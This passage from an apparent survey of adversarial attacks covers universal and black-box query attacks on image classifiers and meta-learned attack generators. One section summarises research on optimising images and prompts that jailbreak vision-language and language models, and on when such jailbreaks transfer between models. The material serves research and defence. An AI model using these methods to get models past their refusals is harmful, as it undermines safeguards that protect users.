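Nakkiran also repeated the relabelling experiment in which a new network trains on perturbed pictures with the wrong labels. The network correctly classified 23.7% of unaltered test pictures when trained with ordinary ℓ∞ perturbations, but only 2.5% when trained with Nakkiran's perturbations. Nakkiran's perturbations therefore contained almost none of the patterns that help to recognise real pictures.

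This fits the theory of Ilyas and colleagues that perturbations transfer when they use predictive but fragile patterns in the data. They replied that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between transfer and these patterns, because the examples that failed to transfer were also useless for learning. They had found a similar link when they trained five architectures on relabelled pictures perturbed to fool a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often.

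Nakkiran's second example has no fragile patterns in the data. The task is to tell all-white pictures from all-black ones, where the pixels are slightly noisy and 10% of the training labels are wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet-18 that had memorised the 10,000 training pictures, including the wrong labels, failed on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so the cause lies in training. Failure on almost every picture doesn't show that the pictures share a weak direction, though, because Nakkiran made a separate perturbation for each one, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments. These experiments don't show whether a universal perturbation can also be specific to one network.

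### Images that jailbreak only one vision-language model

Some attacks on vision-language models transfer across inputs but not across models. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with harmful requests it should refuse, on more than 40 open models. They optimised a single image to make a model comply with many different written requests, and they could change every pixel freely.

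An image optimised against one model always worked on that model, usually within 500 gradient steps, and for a wide range of requests. It had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model. An image optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight and took no more steps than an image for one, but it failed on every model outside the group.

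Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for models similar enough for transfer to occur. They started several models from identical weights and changed one part of the training:

- Some models trained on extra data. An image made for the original raised their harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the original.
- One model trained in two stages. In the first stage, only the connector between the image encoder and the language model learned, and in the second the language model learned too. The original had trained both together. The image did not transfer at all.
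- One model simply trained for longer. After three passes through the data instead of one, its score was about 40%, close to the 30% it had without an attack.

In the last result, the architecture, starting weights and data were all the same, yet more training was enough to remove most of a weakness shared across many requests. Transfer became strong only when the researchers optimised an image against eight models closely related to the target, and even that image failed on the model with two-stage training.

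They suggest that images give the attacker too much freedom. A text attack that chooses 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities, while a 512 × 512 picture has about 10 to the power of two million. With so many options, an attacker can easily find an image that works on only one model. This can't be the whole explanation, because perturbations for image classifiers often transfer between models even though they also have a vast number of possible values.

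The attacker's goal probably matters as well. Huang and colleagues' universal perturbation damaged the captions of several vision-language models, but it only had to push each picture's encoding away from its usual place, which can be done in many ways, whereas a jailbreak has to make the model give a particular kind of answer.

### Attacks on inputs and on representations

Gupta and colleagues instead propose that models trained on similar data learn to give similar outputs for the same inputs, but may store information internally in quite different ways. Attacks that change the input should therefore transfer between models, while attacks that change a model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from the input, should transfer only if the other model arranges its numbers similarly.

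In a simple case, two networks with different internal representations provably have the same adversarial weaknesses. Suppose one network computes f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of H internal numbers and w is a list of weights. A second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so the networks give the same output for every input, and any perturbation of x changes both outputs equally.

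Suppose the attacker adds δ to the internal numbers instead. The first network's output changes by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ). If Q is a random rotation and δ is the best attack on the first network, δ is equally likely to help or hurt the attacker on the second. The average size of its effect there, as a share of the effect on the first network, is about √(2/(πH)). With H = 512 internal numbers, that is 3.5%.

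Their experiments mostly follow this pattern. On the ten ResNet-18s, perturbations added to hidden layers worked on the networks they came from but did much worse on the other copies, apart from some success at the first layer. The researchers also tested soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed directly into a language model in place of words. A soft prompt that jailbroke one model usually had no effect on others. But text that they optimised against two vision-language models also worked on some of 14 others, with success rates from 0% to 100%, and tended to do better on models with the same language model inside.

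Gupta and colleagues argue that an image sent to a vision-language model acts more like a change to the model's internal representation than like an ordinary input. The image encoder and connector turn the picture into numbers that go straight into the language model, and each connector arranges them differently. When the researchers optimised those numbers directly, after the connector, the attack did transfer. This agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that training the connector differently prevented transfer altogether.

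The proof does not cover this case, though. The picture is an input to the whole vision-language model, and the proof would predict perfect transfer between two models that respond identically to every picture. The failed transfers show that the models respond differently to these unusual pictures, but the proof does not explain why. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation. They also list studies in which adversarial images did transfer between vision-language models, but those attacks altered meaningful picture content, aimed only to produce toxic text, or worked on one request at a time.

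### Model families

Developers often fine-tune (further train) one pretrained language model for many purposes, producing a family of related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on three datasets and saved versions along the way, producing 13 related models. Soft prompts transferred well among these, often without any loss. The models' internal representations had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, while the average was below 0.05 for models that different developers had trained independently. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that models merged from fine-tuned versions of the same pretrained model can also share weaknesses, even when every version had safety training.

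Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on each of 20 open models from three families. To compare two models' representations, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and checked whether the models placed the same prompts close together. A jailbreak's strength on one model was a good predictor of its success on another in every pair with highly similar representations, but in only some of the less similar pairs.

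This correlation alone can't separate architecture from data, since models in one family usually share much of both. Angell and colleagues therefore trained each of three models to imitate a model from another family, using that model's answers to harmless questions. The imitators' representations became more like those of the models they copied, and jailbreaks that worked on the imitators transferred better to those models. Each imitator kept its own architecture, so the increase in transfer came from what it had learned.

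## How can a black-box attacker find and reuse one perturbation?

A black-box attacker can compute a universal perturbation by querying the target about many different images. The original algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needs access to the model itself. But the attacker's goal is an average over images, and queries are enough to estimate an average. The attacker wants the perturbation δ, within the budget, that maximises

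F(δ) = average over images x of L(x + δ, y),

where y is the correct label of x and L measures the model's error. One query about one image gives L(x + δ, y) for that image, which is a noisy measurement of F(δ). The images work like the people in an opinion poll, so the attacker doesn't need to ask about any one of them more than once or twice.

Suppose that adding a small pattern z to δ would raise the error on 60% of images and lower it by the same amount on the other 40%. A test on one image would correctly show that z helps the attack 60% of the time, while the majority result from 100 images would do so about 97% of the time. If every pattern raised the error on half the images and lowered it equally on the other half, more queries would be useless, because there would be no common direction to find.

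Once the attacker has δ, each further image takes a single query. If computing δ takes 80,000 queries, that is as many as attacking 80 images separately at 1,000 queries each. For more than 80 images, reusing δ takes fewer queries in total, although separate attacks usually succeed more often.

### One or two queries per image

A defender can often spot an ordinary black-box attack because it sends thousands of slightly different versions of one picture. In *You Only Query Once*, Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021) therefore allow the attacker only one or two queries per picture. Their attacks need the model's class scores to compute the error.

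To keep the search small, they look for a tile of a few pixels and repeat it across the whole picture. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet with one query per picture, the tile has 3 × 3 pixels with three colour values each. The attacker thus has to choose 27 numbers instead of more than 150,000. The search uses CMA-ES, a standard method for optimising without gradients:

1. Draw 150 tiles at random from a bell-shaped distribution.
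2. Add each tile, repeated to full size, to a different picture. Query the model and compute the error.
3. Rank the tiles by error.
4. Move the distribution towards the highest-ranked tiles and adjust its shape, so that later tiles vary more in the directions that seemed to matter.
5. Repeat with new pictures until none are left.

With 40,000 pictures, this allows about 267 rounds. A tile can rank high simply because its picture was close to the decision boundary. Some of this noise has little effect on CMA-ES because the method uses the tiles' ranking rather than their exact errors, and because chance differences average out over many rounds.

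The version with two queries per picture estimates a gradient. The attacker picks a pattern z and queries each of ten pictures twice, once with a little of z added to the current perturbation and once with it subtracted. The difference between the two errors shows whether z helps on that picture. Some pictures are easier to fool than others, but this affects both queries about equally, so taking the difference removes most of that noise. The attacker averages the differences, repeats the test with other patterns and new pictures, and updates the perturbation.

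Willmott and colleagues tested the perturbations on pictures that the attacks had not used and that the model originally classified correctly:

| Dataset and network | Pictures used | One query each | Two queries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 500 | 15.1% | 88.7% |
| MNIST, small network | 1,000 | 49.9% | 89.2% |
| MNIST, small network | 60,000 | 83.6% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 50,000 | 74.1% | 75.9% |
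| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 40,000 | 67.5% | 71.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 40,000 | 61.0% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 40,000 | 67.5% | 76.9% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 40,000 | 72.4% | 64.1% |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 40,000 | 22.0% | 45.8% |

The last column involves twice as many queries as the one before it, so the MNIST results allow a fairer comparison. With 1,000 queries in total, the attacker fooled the model on 88.7% of digits by querying it twice about each of 500 pictures, but on only 49.9% by querying it once about each of 1,000 pictures. A second query about the same picture helped much more than a query about a new one, at least with these two algorithms.

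The ℓ∞ budgets were large, at 0.3 for MNIST, 16/255 for CIFAR-10 (about twice the RobustBench budget) and 12.75/255 for ImageNet (about three times the RobustBench budget).

#### Targeted attacks

Making the model give a particular wrong label took far more queries. Small tiles generally failed, so on ImageNet the attacker had to search over 1,200 numbers with one query per picture and 3,072 with two. However, the attacker can use any collection of photographs, even without correct labels, because the attack only compares the target label's score with the highest other score.

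With two queries per picture and 4 million in total, ResNet-50 gave the target label for 52% of pictures when the target was "terrapin", 51% for "panpipe" and 44% for "ocarina". With one query per picture, Willmott and colleagues tried only "ocarina" and reached 21% after 40 million queries. That total seems inconsistent with one query per picture, since they say the extra dataset has 14 million pictures. Their abstract reports a success rate above 66% for two queries on ImageNet, but the detailed results do not support this. The only similar figure there is 66.8%, the average over the ten MNIST classes.

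Success also depended heavily on the target class. With two queries per picture, the success rate ranged from 2% for the digit 1 to 100% for the digit 8. On CIFAR-10, also with two queries per picture, it ranged from 14% for "horse" to 84% for "frog". Willmott and colleagues acknowledge that the number of queries used on ImageNet is impractical for a real attack.

### When the model returns only labels

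An attacker who sees only the model's labels learns very little from a single image but more from a batch. Some images in the batch usually lie close to the decision boundary, so a slightly better perturbation changes a few more labels. With 256 images, the share of wrong labels changes in steps of 0.4 percentage points, which is fine enough to serve as a score. The attacker can therefore start searching for a universal perturbation from zero, without first needing an image that the model already mislabels.

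Hogan and Kailkhura (2018), in *Universal Decision-Based Black-Box Perturbations*, described a universal black-box attack that needs only labels, before Willmott and colleagues presented theirs as the first universal attacks in that setting. The attacker picks a direction and tries different lengths to find how far a perturbation has to go before a chosen share of the sample images change label. This distance usually varies smoothly with the direction, even though the labels change abruptly. The attacker then changes the direction slightly at random and measures again. Hogan and Kailkhura found faint perturbations with high fooling rates on a small CIFAR-10 network, but they don't report how many queries this took.

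#### Building the perturbation from stripes

In *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020), Wu, Zhou and colleagues build the perturbation from diagonal lines. In each round, they try adding a line to one colour channel of the current perturbation, then try subtracting it instead. They keep whichever version fools the model on more of the sample images. A momentum term favours changes similar to earlier successful ones, so that later rounds do not undo them.

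Wu and colleagues used 500 ImageNet pictures to make a perturbation that fooled VGG-16 on 77% of new pictures. With only 32 pictures, the rate was above 50%. Two older methods with full access to the network reached 58% and 56% with 500 pictures and a similar ℓ2 size. The perturbation's ℓ2 size of about 3,900 was nearly twice what Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had allowed. Wu and colleagues don't count queries, but trying two versions of the perturbation on 500 pictures in each of 1,000 rounds would take a million queries.

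Much of this success seems to come from the stripes rather than from what the attacker learned by querying the target. Wu and colleagues made a perturbation for each of five networks and tested all five on every network. The perturbation made for VGG-16 worked better on each of the other four networks than the one made by querying that network. For example, it fooled ResNet-101 on 38% of pictures, compared with 33% for ResNet-101's own perturbation. In a test on handwritten digits, stripes fooled the model on 83% of images, compared with 45% for random patterns of about the same size.

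#### How many images per step?

Yu, Jeon and Hwang (2023), in *Decision-BADGE*, choose a random pattern for each update, add it to and subtract it from the perturbation, and query the same batch of images with both versions. The difference between the two shares of wrong labels determines how far the perturbation moves along the pattern, and in which direction. They varied the batch size on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 while keeping the number of updates at about 200,000:

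| Images per update | Fooling rate | Total queries (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 0.4 million |
| 32 | 83% | 13 million |
| 64 | 87% | 26 million |
| 256 | 88% | 102 million |
| 512 | 87% | 205 million |

With one image per update, the two labels are usually the same, so the attacker usually learns nothing. Thirty-two images per update are enough for most of the benefit. The comparison holds the number of updates constant, so it doesn't show which batch size works best for a fixed number of queries.

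Averaging also makes up for nearly all the information lost when the attacker can't see the model's scores. On the same network, the best attack that used scores had a fooling rate of 88.2%, compared with 87.2% for the attack that used only labels. Scores might still help an attacker limited to fewer queries.

At an ℓ∞ limit of 10/255, the label-only attack fooled three convolutional networks on 64% to 88% of CIFAR-10 pictures and two transformers on 58% and 66%. Random noise of the same ℓ2 size fooled them on 7% to 24%. But each attack took about 80 million queries, enough for 8,000 queries on each of the 10,000 pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set. Yu and colleagues also ran SimBA, which uses the network's output scores and attacks each picture separately. It reached a 78% success rate on ResNet-18 with 19 million updates in total. If each update took one or two queries, attacking every test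 picture separately took fewer queries than finding the universal perturbation. Yu and colleagues leave reducing the number of queries to future work.

### Searching only a few parameters

An attacker can save far more queries by choosing the general form of the perturbation in advance. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, use Perlin noise, a computer-graphics technique for drawing natural-looking textures. Their version has four parameters. Two set the horizontal and vertical size of the pattern's features, and a third sets the amount of detail. These three shape a smooth random surface S. The final pattern is sin(2πφS), and the fourth parameter, φ, sets the number of bands.

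The researchers drew 1,000 such patterns at random and added each one to 5,000 ImageNet pictures, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. Inception v3 mislabeled 57.7% of the pictures with the median pattern and 73.2% with the best, compared with 27.0% with random noise. These figures include the 22.3% of pictures that the model misclassified without any perturbation. If those all stayed wrong, the median pattern fooled the model on about 46% of the other pictures, and noise on 6%. An attacker therefore has a good chance of success before querying the model.

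Optimising the parameters improved the attack relatively little. Co and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which predicts from the results so far which parameters to try next. The search used only the model's output labels and tested each pattern on 50 pictures. It settled within about 100 patterns, or 5,000 queries, and found one that led to the wrong label on 71.4% of new pictures. One in 50 random patterns achieved a rate of at least 70.2%.

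#### One pattern for each picture

If the model returns scores, an attacker can also use the same four parameters to attack individual pictures quickly. With at most 100 queries per picture, this attack succeeded on 91.6% of the pictures that the model had classified correctly, and the successful attacks took an average of 7 queries. A general attack called Bandits succeeded on only 36.7% within the same limit.

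Co and colleagues describe their four-parameter attack as 100 times more efficient than Bandits, because Bandits took 888 queries on average when allowed up to 10,000. But with that limit, Bandits succeeded on 96.9% of pictures, including hard ones on which the four-parameter attack failed. Raising the four-parameter attack's limit from 100 to 1,000 queries increased its success rate by only 1.2 percentage points, probably because no pattern of this kind works on the remaining pictures.

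Part of the attack's speed also comes from pictures that are easy to fool. Some pictures were sensitive to most patterns and others to almost none, and mostly the same pictures were sensitive to both Perlin noise and a second type of texture. The attacker saves queries by knowing in advance which textures tend to disturb convolutional networks, not by using what the attack learns from one picture on the next.

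#### A single wave

Tsuzuku and Sato reduce the search to two whole numbers, the horizontal and vertical frequencies of a striped pattern. The attacker tries each pair of frequencies on a batch of pictures and keeps the pair that changes the most labels, so this attack needs only the model's predicted labels. CIFAR-10 pictures allow about 512 different pairs. Testing each pair on 100 pictures would take about 51,000 queries, plus 100 for the original labels.

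Larger images have many more frequencies, about 25,000 at 224 × 224 pixels, but the attacker doesn't need to test them all. Convolutional filters are small, so they respond similarly to similar frequencies. Tsuzuku and Sato suggest using Bayesian optimisation here too, though they don't report how many queries it would take.

On CIFAR-100, the best waves changed 72% to 96% of the labels that four convolutional networks assigned, at a budget of 10/255, compared with 13% to 26% for random noise. On ImageNet, a single frequency used against all four networks still changed around 40% of labels, compared with at most 12% for noise. Once someone has found a frequency like this, other attackers can use it without any search.

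#### Why so few parameters are enough

These searches depend on different pictures sharing weak directions. Perlin patterns and single waves make up a tiny part of all possible perturbations, and if each picture had its own unrelated weak directions, there would be no reason to expect a pattern that fools a model on one picture to work on the next. Size alone doesn't explain why these patterns succeed, since random noise with the same ℓ∞ budget does much worse.

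The success of Perlin noise patterns shows that weaknesses are shared, but not that they are specific to the target model. With one Perlin noise pattern added, VGG-19 mislabeled 87% of pictures, ResNet-50 77% and Inception v3 73%. Even a network trained on adversarial examples from several other models mislabeled 46%, compared with 20% of the original pictures.

The table compares the costs of the untargeted universal attacks. The success rates are not directly comparable, because the datasets, networks and budgets differ.

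| Attack | Model returns | Approximate queries | Success rate | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co and colleagues, four parameters | Labels | 5,000 | 63%* | Inception v3, ImageNet |
| Willmott and colleagues, one query per picture | Scores | 40,000 | 67% | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
| Willmott and colleagues, two queries per picture | Scores | 80,000 | 71% | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
| Wu and colleagues, stripes | Labels | 1 million | 77% | VGG-16, ImageNet |
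| Yu and colleagues, random patterns | Labels | 80 million | 86% | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 |

*Calculated by leaving out pictures that the model already misclassified.

Willmott and colleagues also attacked Inception v3, where their two-query method had a success rate of 46% after 80,000 queries. The four-parameter search did better with 5,000 queries, though its perturbation budget was a quarter larger. Restricting the search to well-chosen textures seems to save more queries than any improvement in how the attacker uses the model's answers.

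### Starting from an earlier perturbation

A perturbation that fails on a new image may still be a good starting point for attacking it. In the earlier example with three images, the perturbation made for image A, at a length of 1.1, moved image B 99% of the way to its decision boundary. If the model returns only labels, the attacker can lengthen the old perturbation until the label changes, then search nearby for a smaller one that also changes it. This starting point might be much closer to the new image than an unrelated photograph would be.

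How much reuse helps depends on the attack. Starting closer to the decision boundary reduces the number of steps, but an attack that estimates a gradient still needs a new estimate at every step. An old perturbation can also be a bad start if it points away from the boundary near the new image.

*Copy and Paste* (Diehl, Brunner and Knoll, 2019) shows how much the starting point can matter in a targeted attack on a model that returns only labels. Such an attack usually starts from a whole photograph of the target class. Diehl and colleagues instead cut out the important part of that photograph, such as a lion's face, and paste it onto the original picture. They prepare 50 versions with different patches, sizes and positions, and query the model about them in order of closeness to the original. They start the attack from the first version that gets the target label, which they usually find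 within ten queries.

On Inception v3, this reduced the median number of queries by 72%, from 5,485 to 1,541. Diehl and colleagues' main result, an 81% reduction, also includes changes to the attack's settings, which lowered the median further to 1,028. After 500 queries, the original attack had succeeded on 4% of pictures; with the new starting points, it had succeeded on 29%.

The patches come from ordinary photographs, so nothing the attacker learns while attacking one picture is reused on the next. The method still relies on something that inputs share, since a lion's face can make the model label many different pictures "lion". But that label is partly correct, because the starting picture contains a real lion's face. Diehl and colleagues themselves argue that a picture in which both a car and a dog are visible should not count as adversarial.

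Two other ways of choosing a starting point also reuse nothing from earlier attacks. Suya and colleagues describe "warm starting", a form of transfer across models in which the attacker first fools a surrogate model on the same picture and begins the queries from there. Du, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks*, start from a plain grey image and place no limit on the perturbation. They could make Inception v3 give any label they chose after 1,701 queries on average, but the result is a patterned grey image, not an altered photograph.

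To test whether reuse helps, one could run the same attack on each new picture from several starting points, including the picture with an earlier picture's perturbation added and the picture with random noise of the same length added. If the earlier perturbation saved no more queries than the noise, any savings would come from starting further from the original picture, not from a shared weakness.

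## How can an attacker learn in advance what works on many inputs?

An attacker can practise on other inputs before querying the target about a new one. The simplest way to reuse that earlier work is to start from an old perturbation. A more ambitious attacker trains a network on thousands of attacks to propose a good perturbation for a new picture, or a good way to search for one.

An attacker can learn in advance through meta-learning, which trains on many tasks so that the learner can handle a new one after only a few examples. In a black-box attack, a task may be a picture, a surrogate model, or both. Practice on many pictures teaches the attacker what the pictures have in common, and practice on many surrogates teaches it what the models have in common. Most methods mix the two, which makes it hard to tell which kind of practice led to a reduction in queries.

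### Knowledge that needs no practice

Without prior knowledge, an attacker learns very little about a gradient from a few queries. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) treats a black-box attack as a search for a unit vector ĝ whose inner product with the true gradient g is as large as possible. By testing a random pattern, the attacker learns that pattern's inner product with g. After k patterns in d dimensions, the best guess typically has a cosine of only about √(k/d) with g. An input image for the network Inception v3 has 268,203 values, so 100 patterns give a cosine of about 0.02.

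Natural evolution strategies (NES), a leading attack of the time, provably came close to the best possible estimate of the gradient under these conditions. At each step, it tests many random patterns and averages them, weighted by the error each one produced. To do much better, an attacker has to know something about the gradient beforehand.

Their own attack, Bandits, uses two priors. One is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so the attacker can treat a square tile of pixels as a single unknown. Tiles of 6 × 6 pixels reduce the number of unknowns 36-fold. The other is that the gradient changes little from one step of an attack to the next. In tests on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, successive gradients typically had a cosine of about 0.9. The attack therefore keeps a running guess v:

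1. Start with v = 0.
2. Draw a random pattern u. Query the picture with a little of v + u added, then with a little of v − u added.
3. Move v towards u if the first query produced the larger error, and away from u otherwise.
4. Move the picture a small step along v. Stop if the label has changed, and otherwise return to step 2 with the current v.

With an ℓ∞ budget and at most 10,000 queries per picture, the results on Inception v3 were as follows:

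| Attack | Pictures on which it failed | Average queries when it succeeded | Average queries on pictures that NES also solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandits, earlier steps only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandits, earlier steps and tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

Averages over successful attacks can mislead. The version in the second row looks slightly worse than NES because its average includes harder pictures on which NES failed.

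Bandits carries nothing over from one picture to the next, since it resets v to zero each time. The tiles help on every picture, but they draw on what pictures are like in general, not on earlier attacks. Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Query Efficiency of Black-box Adversarial Attack*, go a little further. They train a network to reconstruct unaltered pictures, then search over its internal variables instead of over pixels. Here too, the attacker learns about pictures rather than about a model's weaknesses.

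Attacks that start from scratch on each image have become much more efficient. Square Attack, which several of the learned methods build on, begins with vertical stripes one pixel wide. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) describes how it then adds squares of random colour at random positions, keeping each one only if it increases the model's error. The stripes are themselves a prior and resemble the patterns that Wu and colleagues and Tsuzuku and Sato found effective on convolutional networks.

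*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) still describes the usual goal of black-box attacks as finding an independent perturbation for each picture. Its own attack trains a tiny network to predict which perturbations will work, and starts over with each new picture. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, it fooled the model on every picture, using a median of 50 queries and a mean of 107. Square Attack used a median of 67 and a mean of 147. Learning from other pictures in advance is useful only if it reduces these already low query counts.

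### Predicting the gradient

Meta Attack uses a network to predict gradients, which replaces most of the queries otherwise needed to estimate them. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Query-Efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, train this network to take in a picture and return a gradient map, with one number for each pixel value. The training data come from several surrogate models, whose true gradients they can compute. They treat each surrogate as one task, so the network learns both how gradients usually relate to pictures and how to adapt quickly when a new model's gradients differ.

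During an attack, the network's prediction determines most steps. At every fifth step on CIFAR-10, the attacker checks the prediction against the target:

1. Pick the 500 pixel values with the largest gradients in the previous map.
2. Estimate the target's gradient at each of them, using two queries per value.
3. Tune the network until its map agrees with these estimates.

One such correction takes about 1,000 queries. Against a ResNet-18, the whole attack averaged 1,583 queries, so it typically made only one or two corrections. The most efficient older attack in the comparison, AutoZoom, averaged 3,112 queries, and Bandits averaged 4,491. But Meta Attack succeeded on 94% of pictures, while AutoZoom succeeded on all of them. The gap in success rates was wider for targeted attacks on a ResNet-34 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Meta Attack succeeded 54% of the time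 with an average of 12,897 queries, and AutoZoom succeeded 95% of the time with an average of 52,174.

Much of what the network learned did not depend on the dataset. A network trained on CIFAR-10 surrogates needed 3,624 queries on average to attack a VGG-19 trained on Tiny ImageNet, while one trained on Tiny ImageNet surrogates needed 3,278. The two datasets have different classes, so the network must have learned something more general about gradients than which patterns belong to which class.

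On handwritten digits, practice reduced the average number of queries only when the network practiced on several surrogates. The network trained this way needed 1,103 queries and succeeded on all digits. An untrained network with random weights needed 1,721 and succeeded on 91%. It did this well because the corrections during each attack also train it. A network that had learned to imitate the gradients of just one surrogate needed 1,899. The main results list 749 queries for the trained network on the same dataset, so these figures are best compared with each other.

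Later attacks without any such practice needed fewer queries than Meta Attack. In tests by Yin and colleagues on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-110, Meta Attack averaged 643 queries and Square Attack averaged 227. On an ImageNet ResNet-18, the averages were 3,303 and 73. A learned prior saves an inefficient attack many queries, but the attack may still be inefficient, so a fair test of the prior compares the same attack with and without it.

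### Learning how to search

An attacker can also learn a search strategy that contains no information about weak directions. *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021) does this for Square Attack. The attack's squares should shrink as it proceeds, and people previously designed the schedule for this by hand. The best schedule depends on the model, the picture and the number of queries available.

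Yatsura and colleagues instead train two small networks, each with two hidden layers of ten units. One sets the size of the next square, using only the number of queries so far and how often recent squares have increased the error. The other selects one of eight colours, using the query count and each colour's recent success. The position of the square stays random. They trained the networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with a single surrogate, an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

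They then attacked 16 other defended CIFAR-10 models and measured what share of pictures each model still classified correctly. The table compares the learned strategy with the better of two hand-designed schedules:

| Queries per picture | Average further drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 500 | 4.3 points |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points |
| 2,500 | 1.6 points |
| 5,000 | 0.4 points |

The learned strategy mostly makes attacks succeed earlier. With enough queries, the hand-designed schedules nearly catch up.

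Neither network takes the picture as input, so the strategy carries over easily to other datasets. On an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50, targeted attacks with 2,500 queries failed on 62.5% of pictures with the usual schedule and 27.8% with the learned one. The improvement is much larger than on the defended models, even though training used only small pictures and an untargeted attack.

Most of the benefit comes from learning the sizes. On one defended model with 500 queries, the learned sizes lowered accuracy from about 80% to 76.9%, and adding the learned colours did not lower it further. The size network keeps the squares large for longer when they succeed and shrinks them sooner when they fail. Against another model, the colour network selected black and white squares more often than other colours.

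Yatsura and colleagues show that attacks on different pictures progress similarly, with coarse changes helping first and fine ones later. This is a weaker kind of sharing than a common direction. Their networks adapt to the target during an attack, but the record of recent successes starts over with each picture.

### One starting point for every picture

A learned prior can be as simple as one perturbation that the attacker adds to every picture before searching. Fu, Sun and Wang (2022), in *Boosting Black-Box Adversarial Attacks with Meta Learning*, train such a perturbation, v, on four surrogates at once. They adjust v slightly to make it more effective on one batch of pictures, test the adjusted version on a second batch, and then change the original v so that the adjusted version would have done better. Unlike a universal perturbation, v only has to work after a small further change.

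In a targeted attack on a CIFAR-10 VGG-13, limited to 600 queries per picture, the starting point made a clear difference:

| Method | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack from the unaltered picture | 85.1% | 271 |
| Start with random noise of the same size added | 88.4% | 240 |
| Start with the learned perturbation added | 96.3% | 130 |
| Ordinary attack guided by a surrogate's gradient at each picture | 82.0% | 137 |

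The second row, noise alone, is a control that most studies of reuse lack. Noise saved about 30 queries and the learned perturbation about 140, so roughly a fifth of the saving may come from starting further from the original picture. The rest depends on a direction that many pictures share. This direction came from the surrogates, so the test shows transfer across inputs and across models together.

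Fu and colleagues used only one target class in this experiment, class 6, which is "frog" in the dataset's usual numbering. Willmott and colleagues had found "frog" the easiest CIFAR-10 class to reach with a universal perturbation, so other classes might benefit less.

### A generator that adapts to each picture

Yin and colleagues treat each picture as a separate task. They call the similarities between perturbations "example-level adversarial transferability", and they designed their Meta Conditional Generator to learn them. The generator produces a perturbation suited to each new picture instead of reusing the same one.

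#### How the generator works

The generator is a conditional flow, a type of network that turns random numbers z into a perturbation δ = g(z; x) for the picture x. Different random numbers give different perturbations, so the network describes a whole distribution of promising ones. Every layer is invertible, which means that one can also start from a perturbation, work back to z, and compute how likely the generator was to produce it:

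log p(δ | x) = log p(z) + Σᵢ log |det Jᵢ|

Here Jᵢ is the Jacobian of the inverse of layer i, and its determinant accounts for how much that layer stretches or compresses the space. With this formula, the researchers can train the generator directly on known perturbations by adjusting its weights to make those perturbations as likely as possible.

For ImageNet, the generator works only with low spatial frequencies, at an eighth of the picture's width and height, which reduces about 150,000 values to about 2,400. This restriction is another prior that the designers chose before any training.

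#### Practice on the surrogate

Training the generator on the target would take a great many queries, so the researchers train it entirely on a surrogate. In the first of two stages, they attack the surrogate on many pictures with projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attack that takes many small gradient steps. They then train the generator to produce perturbations like the ones PGD found.

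The second stage is meta-learning, with an algorithm called Reptile. Let φ stand for all the generator's weights.

1. Take a batch of 16 pictures.
2. For each picture i, start from φ and adjust the weights in four steps, so that the generator's perturbations fool the surrogate on that picture. Call the result φᵢ.
3. Move φ a little towards the average of these results: φ ← φ + β · (1/16) Σᵢ (φᵢ − φ), where β is a small number.
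4. Repeat with new pictures.

Averaging separates shared knowledge from knowledge about one picture. Suppose a weight is 0, and adjusting it for four pictures gives 3, 1, 2 and 2. The average change is 2, so Reptile increases the weight. If the four results were 3, −3, 2 and −2, they would cancel and the weight would stay at 0. Adjustments that help on many pictures therefore build up in φ, and the attacker makes those that suit only one picture when it encounters that picture.

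#### The attack on the target

The attacker then works through the pictures one after another:

1. **Tune the surrogate.** Take some earlier pictures, their adversarial versions, and the scores that the target gave both. Add the target's scores for the new, unaltered picture. Adjust the surrogate's last three layers until its own scores are similar.
2. **Tune the generator.** Adjust it for the new picture in a few steps, using the tuned surrogate. This takes no queries.
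3. **Query the target.** Draw a perturbation from the generator and try it. If it fails, pass it to an ordinary black-box attack as a starting point.
4. **Save the target's answers** for use on later pictures.

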